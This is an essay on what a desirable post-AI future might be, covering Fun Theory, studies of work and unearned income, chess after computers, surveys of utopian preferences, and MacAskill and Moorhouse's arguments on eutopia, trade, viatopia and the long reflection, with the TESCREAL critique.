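Yudkowsky reached a different conclusion in Fun Theory, a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in December 2008 and January 2009. LessWrong's *Fun theory* describes its aim as keeping people's curiosity and love of learning alive, and preventing the boredom they might suffer once much better minds had exhausted every challenge. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) condenses the theory into advice for anyone imagining a world worth living in. The first rule is to think about an ordinary day after people have got used to the place. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but two months later he might not be having much fun.

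Much of Yudkowsky's advice is about effort. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, so a good future would replace drudgery with better challenges rather than rest. People should keep learning new things, and their intelligence should grow at a pace that lets them continue to learn. Yudkowsky used Peer, a Greg Egan character who carves furniture legs, as an example of someone with nothing left to learn from his work after the first few thousand pieces. He also wanted people to do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand, whereas most imagined utopias give people more buttons that do more for them.

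Suits and Danaher could accept nearly all of that, but not his demand that people's efforts have lasting consequences for their own lives and for people they care about. He wrote that playing one great video game after another does not add up to a life story. The result of a golf match matters only to people who care about golf, while a woman who settles a feud between two families in her village changes how her neighbours live for years.

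The demand explains his complaint about Banks's Culture, whose Minds are characters in the story and leave the humans no important part to play. He wanted a superintelligence that was not a person and only upheld background rules that worked like laws of nature, as he had imagined in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. If the superintelligence never helped settle feuds, villagers would have to settle them, and it would matter who was good at it.

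But it is hard to regard a superintelligence as a law of nature when it could help and doesn't. Suppose the woman fails and one family drives out the other. The AI could have prevented this with a few words, so people's efforts mattered only because it kept silent. They may reasonably ask it to speak up, and each time it agrees, their efforts will matter a little less. Yudkowsky can reply that people might prefer, on reflection, to live under rules that leave such things to them. Many would probably agree about feuds, but hardly anyone would if a child's life were at stake, and effort has mattered most in cases like that. His demand is therefore easiest to meet in moderately important matters, such as friendships, local politics and bringing up children, where failure hurts but doesn't destroy anyone, and these would still give people a good deal more to do than golf would.

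### When people can afford to work less

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off in a hundred years. He thought they would need to work less than fifteen hours a week, but that most would still want some work to be content. He therefore proposed sharing out the work that remained, perhaps in fifteen-hour weeks. But he dreaded the change, because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy" (quoted in The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*).

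Keynes was about right on income, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold per person in Britain and the United States, but wrong about hours. A British manual worker's normal week was about 48 hours in 1930, and full-time workers in Britain now average 36 or 37. That is a fall of about a quarter, whereas a fifteen-hour week would have meant a fall of more than two thirds. People also study for longer and spend more years in retirement. But the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found that average paid hours for Americans aged 25 to 54 hardly changed between 1900 and 2005, because women took on as much paid work as men gave up.

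The failure of Keynes's forecast shows what people do when their labour becomes more valuable. It doesn't show that they can't do without work. As pay rises, an hour of leisure costs more in lost wages, and there is more to buy with those wages. Bostrom says that greed has triumphed over sloth, partly because people keep trying to outdo one another. A solved world would be close to the opposite case, because labour would be worthless. Greedy people couldn't choose to earn more by working, since nobody would pay them.

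Giving people money without raising their wages is a better test. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reports a trial in Texas and Illinois that Sam Altman helped to fund. It randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the others and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent the extra time mostly on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant rise in education overall, though younger participants may have studied more. In a companion paper on health, they found that stress fell considerably at first, but the benefit did not last.

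This result will reassure people who feared that a guaranteed income would lead to idleness and disappoint those who hoped for a burst of art and study. But it is weak evidence about a post-scarcity world, because participants could not safely give up work for $12,000 a year that would stop after three years, and the people around them were still working.

Lottery prizes last longer and can be much larger. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish lottery players who won different amounts by chance. Winners cut their annual earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so a winner of $100,000 would earn around $1,000 a year less. The fall came quickly, lasted for years and was similar for men and women and across ages. Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 players five to 22 years after their draws. Large prizes made people more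 satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. It was small, at roughly 0.04 of a standard deviation for every $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still.

Contrary to the folklore about lottery winners, unearned money evidently did not ruin these people. But most of them kept working, and those who stopped could have gone back. Their employers, patients or pupils still wanted them. So while the studies are good evidence of how people live when they have plenty of money, they are hardly any evidence of how people would live if nobody needed them.

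An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh comes closer to that, though in terrible circumstances. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 people who had almost no chance of paid work. They gave some a simple job and others the same amount of money for no work, and compared both with a control group. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did. When asked, 66 per cent of those with jobs were willing to carry on for a while without pay.

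The refugee result is the most worrying of these for anyone who expects people to be happy without work, but it is unclear what the job gave the refugees. Games and crafts might do as well if the job helped by giving them a reason to get up and something to concentrate on, but not if it helped by making them believe that somebody needed the work. The refugees had also lost their homes, could not leave freely, and had none of the schools, clubs and entertainments that a rich society would offer.

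### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is one small part of life in which machines have already made people redundant. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600. Ratings from separate pools of players are not strictly comparable, but if these are taken at face value, he would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the best programs.

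People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million registered members, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Far fewer people watch programs play each other online, even though the programs play at a far higher standard. Nobody needs a human to find the best move, but human players still want human opponents, and spectators want to see somebody who might crack under pressure. This supports Bostrom's point about purposes that come from other people.

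Chess has also faced a version of Alexander's problem with weightlifting. Top players now memorise long opening sequences that programs have checked, so some of their games depend more on preparation than on thinking at the board. One response is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting positions, too many to memorise thoroughly. An unnecessary obstacle lasts only as long as somebody keeps people from going round it, so tournament officials search players for hidden devices, and chess websites ban people who get help from a program.

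Banning computers from competition has not satisfied every player. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. For him, part of the point had been to find the best that anyone could do, and no ban could restore that. An amateur who plays for the company and the struggle can still have both.

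Chess resembles a solved world more closely than a guaranteed income does, because machines play better than people and people still play. But nobody ever needed a game of chess, so machines did not take away players' usefulness the way they would take away a surgeon's. Most players also have jobs and families that depend on them. A few professionals and enthusiasts spend nearly all their time on chess, and some of them seem very happy, but they chose it over other lives in which somebody would have needed them.

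## Which futures to aim for

A chess professional and a hospice nurse would probably want different things from a world where nothing needs doing. Anyone who hopes to bring about a good future has to find out what people want and decide what to do when their answers conflict.

### What people say they want

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says he found almost no research on which ideal societies appeal to people. He took some descriptions of such societies from books, wrote others himself, and had several hundred people rate them online on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4. The best-rated one was a world where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and where everyone can afford what they want, has strong friendships and feels happy. Its top rating surprised him because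 his respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. They also gave a government-focused utopia a terrible score.

Respondents seem to favour letting people choose how they live, but the winning description included wealth, friendship and happiness as well as freedom. A shorter version without the wealth and happiness still came third, so freedom itself probably appealed to them somewhat. But they may have assumed that everyone would have the money to use it.

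People agreed much more about single features than about whole utopias. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of race and gender discrimination each scored 4.5 or higher. Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. If 90 per cent of readers like each of ten features, and liking one is unrelated to liking another, only about 35 per cent will like all ten.

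Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, because they leave out conflict; homogeneous, because an author can't describe a thousand ways of life; and alien, because most people feel that way about any world very different from their own. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each detail sounds like an improvement, but he pictures people playing tennis half-heartedly and wondering what it's all for. An author can avoid these faults by promising only freedom, but that gives readers nothing to picture.

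Karnofsky's own attempt at a solution is a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without disease, hunger or violence, and another to constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds in between, where people still compete and quarrel over art, games and science. Each person picks a door and a way to reconsider, such as using a secret pass code, or forgetting the waiting room and finding herself back there after ten years. Anyone may add a door. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though none of the four worlds satisfies him on its own.

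Larger surveys have weaknesses of their own. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gathered answers from 14,866 people on questions such as who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of the 12 futures in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* they preferred. Anyone could take part, so the answers come from people interested enough in AI to look for the survey. Some of the wording also favours one answer. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), the short guide to the futures, describes the benevolent dictator as an AI that enforces strict rules, "but most people view this as a good thing", so respondents who worry about what it would be like to live there have already read that most inhabitants approve.

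For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, during one week of December 2025. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, the central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the answers. daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI* lists the most common hopes as excelling at work (19 per cent), managing daily life (14 per cent) and personal transformation (14 per cent). According to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, 27 per cent of users feared the chatbot's mistakes and 16 per cent feared that people would become less able to think critically. Sim, in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*, quotes Anthropic's observation that hope and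 alarm coexisted within each person rather than dividing people into camps.

These are the hopes of people who already use Claude and were willing to talk to it about itself. The question also asked what AI would do "for you", so someone who wants a hundred religions to survive, or wants nobody to rule the world, had little reason to say so. Anthropic therefore learned a good deal about what users want from a product, but little about what kind of civilisation they would choose.

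Americans are clearer about who should decide. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, with little difference between supporters of different parties. The Future of Life Institute, which published Tegmark's survey, reported in October 2025 that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by the industry. Both organisations have a stake in the subject, but their interests differ and their results are consistent.

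### How good a free and happy world would be

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, describes a future that would delight most of Karnofsky's respondents. A hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. This "common-sense utopia", as MacAskill and Moorhouse call it, is close to what a framework like Nozick's is supposed to make possible. They argue that it could still be only a small fraction as good as the best future within reach.

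MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future a eutopia if it is at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one. They define these percentages using gambles. A future is half as good as the best if it is as good as a coin toss between the best future and human extinction. Anyone who rates common-sense utopia at 40 per cent must therefore consider the coin toss a better prospect than that utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that taking the gamble with other people's lives could still be wrong.

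They think eutopia is hard to reach partly because the parts of a good future may multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a future's value depends on its scores, from 0 to 1, on five things, such as happiness, freedom, variety, how people treat digital minds, and how they use the resources of space.

| Scores on the five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 on all five | 0.8 | 0.33 |
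| 1 on four, 0.1 on the fifth | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| 1 on four, 0 on the fifth | 0.8 | 0 |

When a future's value is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, a society that does well on all five gets only a third of the possible value, and a single failure can remove nearly all of it. If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average value is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand reaches 0.48.

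A future might fail without the people in it ever noticing. Suppose they own digital minds that enjoy serving them. Nobody complains, but the minds may be far worse off than they could have been, or ownership itself may be wrong. Giving these minds full rights isn't clearly safe either, because they could soon outvote everyone else and end whatever was distinctively human. Or suppose society fills up with beings in a state of simple bliss. That is a triumph if conscious experience is all that matters, but close to a total loss if friendship and understanding matter too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there is often no policy that is even acceptable on every reasonable view, and they don't say which view is right.

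But the figure of 0.33, the product of five factors each scored at 0.8, partly reflects how finely the factors were divided. If you split freedom into freedom of movement and freedom of belief, and score each at 0.8, the product falls to 0.26 although nothing in the world has changed. Taking the fifth root of a product of five factors, or the sixth root of six, removes this effect and gives 0.8 in both cases. A single zero would still make the result zero, so the warning about single failures holds however the factors are divided.

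The scores would not be independent either. People wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably use space well too. If all five scores always matched, the average product would be 0.17 instead of 0.03. Multiplying the scores may also give some factors too much weight. A galaxy of happy people who were all alike would still contain many good lives, whereas a galaxy of beings who felt nothing might well be worth nothing.

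Many liberals would reject the whole approach. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the opposing view "easygoing liberalism", which holds that a future is about as good as it could be once people have plenty and can live however they choose. History offers this view some support. Slavery, the subjection of women and religious persecution all forced people into lives they had not chosen, and a society built on consent and a real right to leave would have prevented most of that. A variety of ways of life also limits the harm done by mistakes.

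However, consent protects only those who can give or refuse it. Farmers now keep tens of billions of animals a year in conditions so bad that MacAskill and Moorhouse think the harm may offset most or all of the gains in human well-being. Animals cannot strike or vote, and engineers could design digital minds that would never want to. An easygoing liberal can accept this and extend protection to animals and digital minds, as common-sense utopia largely does. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether failing to create a happy person is a loss. If it isn't, leaving galaxies empty harms no one, but if it is, a utopia in one galaxy is worth almost nothing compared with one in all 20 billion galaxies that people might reach.

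Someone who finds the first view fanatical might say that value has an upper limit, so a big enough good future is near the top. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this rarely helps. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it still roughly doubles its value. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and goods and bads are counted separately, then tiny flaws matter enormously. A civilisation spread across 10²² star systems that got one part in 10²² wrong would contain a whole star system's worth of suffering. The view becomes easygoing only if goods cancel bads before the limit applies. But then a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia, which is hard to believe.

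These arguments are strong against anyone who accepts that futures have measurable amounts of value. Many liberals deny this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set such views aside without calling them unreasonable. Someone who denies it can say that common-sense utopia and a galaxy of blissful minds are both good, but that neither is worth some percentage of the other. Even if value is measurable, a future worth a thousandth of the best one could be wonderful for everybody in it.

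The percentages matter most for deciding what to work on. MacAskill suggests, as an illustration, an 80 per cent chance that humanity survives this century and a surviving future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would then add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10), whereas making surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90), or 36 times as much. But 72 per cent is the most that success could add, and MacAskill concedes that improving the far future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe. He puts the two in the same range of priority.

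### Trade between people who want different things

Even if the best future is a narrow target, people might reach it by agreeing on what it is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that this is unlikely. People with different beliefs agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, the differences in purpose will matter more, and people who agree now may want very different futures.

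Great wealth might not make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they could give away $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give about $50 billion. Some would attribute this to wants that billionaires have yet to satisfy, but even people a million times richer might still have such wants. A man who likes the sight of his own statue, for example, may prefer two galaxies of statues to one.

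MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose two groups have equal power. The Gardeners want ordinary human life to continue undisturbed, and 1 per cent of all resources would satisfy them completely if it included the whole Solar System. The Builders want as many flourishing minds as possible, so they value each additional share of resources as much as the last. If they split every place equally, each group would get half of the Solar System and half of everything else. If the Gardeners instead trade their claims elsewhere for the Builders' half of the Solar System, both groups get nearly everything they want.

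Trade achieves much less if the second group also always wants more. Suppose the Builders share the universe with Archivists, who want as many perfect records of the past as possible.

| Groups | Equal split | Best trade |
|---|---|---|
| Gardeners and Builders | 50% each | Gardeners 100%, Builders 99% |
| Builders and Archivists, with nothing in common | 50% each | 50% each |
| Builders and Archivists, if one project can serve both at 90% efficiency | 50% each | 90% each |

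In the last row, the Archivists might store their records in the memories of the Builders' flourishing minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse call something like this a hybrid good, and they expect such goods to be rare when each side wants something very specific. Groups with similar values may find it harder to trade than groups with different ones. For example, two people who value worship above all else but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

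Superintelligent negotiators would help by finding bargains that people overlook and writing contracts that nobody could break. But the Gardeners do well only because they start with half of everything. If they started with nothing, they would depend on the Builders' kindness. Timing also matters, because people whose wants are modest now might settle for a comfortable home and let others have the galaxies, but might want galaxies themselves once they are very rich.

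Trade can't promote values that no decision-maker holds. Suppose that one person in a thousand cares about the right thing. A million decision-makers chosen at random would include about a thousand such people to bargain for it, but a group of ten would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including even one. This is an argument against concentrating power, even in well-meaning rulers. Majority rule has a related weakness. A majority that slightly dislikes something may ban it, even though a small group values it above all else and would gladly have compensated the majority for allowing it.

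Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he would prefer that she had never been there. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if bad things weigh more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of a future's value. A central enforcer could forbid anyone to create suffering as a bargaining tool, which seems one of its easiest rules to justify. But groups that care about nothing others could hurt would give up an advantage by agreeing to this rule, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would agree.

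MacAskill once guessed that a future in which humanity survives would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He has since raised his guess to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about trade and agreement. These numbers are personal judgements about questions nobody has data on, and they are mainly useful for showing that the arguments made him more optimistic.

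### Three ways to aim

Someone who doesn't know what the best future is could still choose between three ways of aiming at one.

| Approach | What people aim at | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed utopia | One complete picture of the ideal society | The picture is wrong and everyone has to live in it |
| One problem at a time | Whatever is most urgent now | A series of sensible steps leads somewhere bad, or past a point of no return |
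| Viatopia | A society able to find its way to a very good future | People disagree about what such a society needs |

Few people still defend the first approach. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended the second under the name "piecemeal engineering", and the writer Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". Karnofsky takes a similar view, writing that people will improve the world step by step rather than design a utopia first. He argues that someone from 300 years ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but might have felt fine about it if she had lived through each change in turn. That is a good reason not to trust our first reaction to a strange future. But Nadia could have approved every small edit that led her away from the violin, so a person's comfort with each step isn't much evidence that the last one is good. Some steps also can't be small, such as claiming distant galaxies,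 which the first people to claim them may keep for ever.

MacAskill proposes the third approach in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He told 80,000 Hours, a research and podcast organisation, that although he is a moral philosopher, he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. Viatopia is meant for people in that position. They can still aim for a state from which they could work out where to go, just as lost hikers can climb to where they can see the land.

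The philosopher John Rawls listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. MacAskill suggests a similar list for whole societies:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technology;
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone poorer;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

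A society also needs a way to choose its direction. In a list he calls provisional, MacAskill proposes keeping many futures possible and helping people reflect on their values. He also wants public debate in which better arguments tend to win, and decisions that give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements would have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

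The list of goods that everyone should want is less neutral than it looks. The Amish, for example, do not think everyone should want more technology. Thomas Nagel objected to Rawls in 1973 that primary goods are more useful for some plans of life than for others, and suit people with individual projects better than people whose way of life depends on everyone around them sharing it. Some of the goods are also useful for bad ends. Better coordination, for example, would help a tyranny last longer.

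MacAskill's main objection to solving one problem at a time is that it doesn't help people decide whether to speed AI up, so as to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down while they become wiser and safer. But his own list includes both abundance and a low risk of catastrophe, with no indication of how much of one is worth how much of the other. Viatopia does make the choice clearer, because people can at least ask which of the two they could still get later. They could still enjoy abundance if it came ten years late, but extinction would be permanent.

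### The long reflection, and who would end it

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier suggested a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and takes its time to work out what kind of society would be best. This period is one possible viatopia. People would do the reflecting themselves, whereas in coherent extrapolated volition an AI predicts the result.

Somebody would have to decide when the reflection was over. An impatient generation might end it after thirty years if a majority vote were enough, while a unanimity rule would let a single person prolong it forever. An AI could judge when opinions had settled, but they can settle because people have stopped listening to dissenters, not only because they have found the truth. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed that the reflection should never end, and that people should treat every answer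 about how to live as provisional. This avoids locking in a mistake, but a civilisation that never acts on any answer gets little benefit from looking for one. A better version would let people act on provisional answers wherever they could undo the result, and delay only irreversible decisions.

Another reader thought the idea utopian, because people who can't agree about anything now won't agree to reflect together. The economist Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection a crazy bad idea in 2021, worried about what it would take to hold everyone back. If one group is free to launch probes to other galaxies while the rest are still thinking, the reflection won't settle what happens there. Stopping that group requires a central enforcer, and it would be hard to find one that people can trust and can remove from power.

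Delay also harms people alive now. About 60 million people die every year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths but might also kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is then worth it if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A reduction that large is quite plausible for the first year or two of careful work but much less plausible for the fiftieth, and a thousand-year reflection would not help people who are dying now.

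A reflection need not delay medicine. Technology and abundance are on MacAskill's list, so people could have cures for cancer and ageing first and argue about the galaxies afterwards. They would mainly postpone settling space, which can wait with fairly little loss. Ord has estimated that as the universe expands, about one part in five billion of what people could ever reach slips out of range each year, so a thousand years of thinking would lose one part in five million. The yearly loss is still about four galaxies, which would pain the Builders, but they would lose far more if people settled the rest on a mistaken plan. Some people alive during the reflection would still have a real complaint. A woman who wants to reshape her mind beyond recognition, or found a colony that no one can ever recall, would be asking for the sort of step the reflection is supposed to postpone.

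### Whether open options are neutral

Not everyone would accept the goal of keeping many futures possible. A devout man who believes that God has already said how people should live sees no merit in preserving the chance that his descendants will stop believing. Some environmentalists see the option of settling other stars as a lasting danger and would like to close it off permanently, so that most of the universe stays wild. Even people who want to keep many futures possible would not want to preserve the option of a hell polis.

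It is also impossible to keep every option open. Leaving Jupiter alone preserves the option of using it later, but a man who wants to build something from it this century loses his chance. A person who refuses to commit to any partner or profession keeps her options open at twenty but has fewer of them by seventy. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that an education will help. The comparison is misleading because the teenager benefits from her own studying, whereas most people who gave something up for a long reflection would be doing so for strangers.

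A weaker principle remains, that people who are unsure should prefer mistakes they can correct. Even the devout man has a reason to accept it if he can't be certain that his side would win a contest to settle the future permanently. The principle requires people to leave others the means to choose differently, but not to doubt their own way of life. Someone who is certain both that he is right and that he would win won't find it persuasive.

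### Present harms

Other critics object to the whole activity of imagining such futures. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose ideals they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the promise of utopia helps companies excuse what they do now, such as exploiting badly paid workers, taking other people's writing and art, and gathering power for themselves. They would like engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

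The ideas could be right despite their disreputable history. The arguments about testing and excuses are stronger. Someone who believes that a eutopia of 20 billion galaxies is at stake can justify almost any present harm as small by comparison. MacAskill says he is not arguing for abandoning common sense when abstract reasoning recommends something harmful. That caution is sensible, but it only helps if people remember it while running a company.

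There is some indirect evidence on whether visions of the far future take attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading news about AI as a threat to humanity's existence made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. Hopeful visions may affect people differently from frightening headlines, though, and the experiments measured what the public worries about, not how legislators spend their time or donors their money. A foundation that pays for a study of galactic property rights can't spend the same money on helping people cut off from their benefits by a faulty program.

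The two kinds of work overlap more than either side tends to admit. MacAskill fears that a few people will control superintelligence and nobody will be able to correct them. Gebru and Torres object to the power a few companies already have. A law that lets outsiders inspect those companies' systems, and lets people appeal a machine's decision to a human, would help with both problems.
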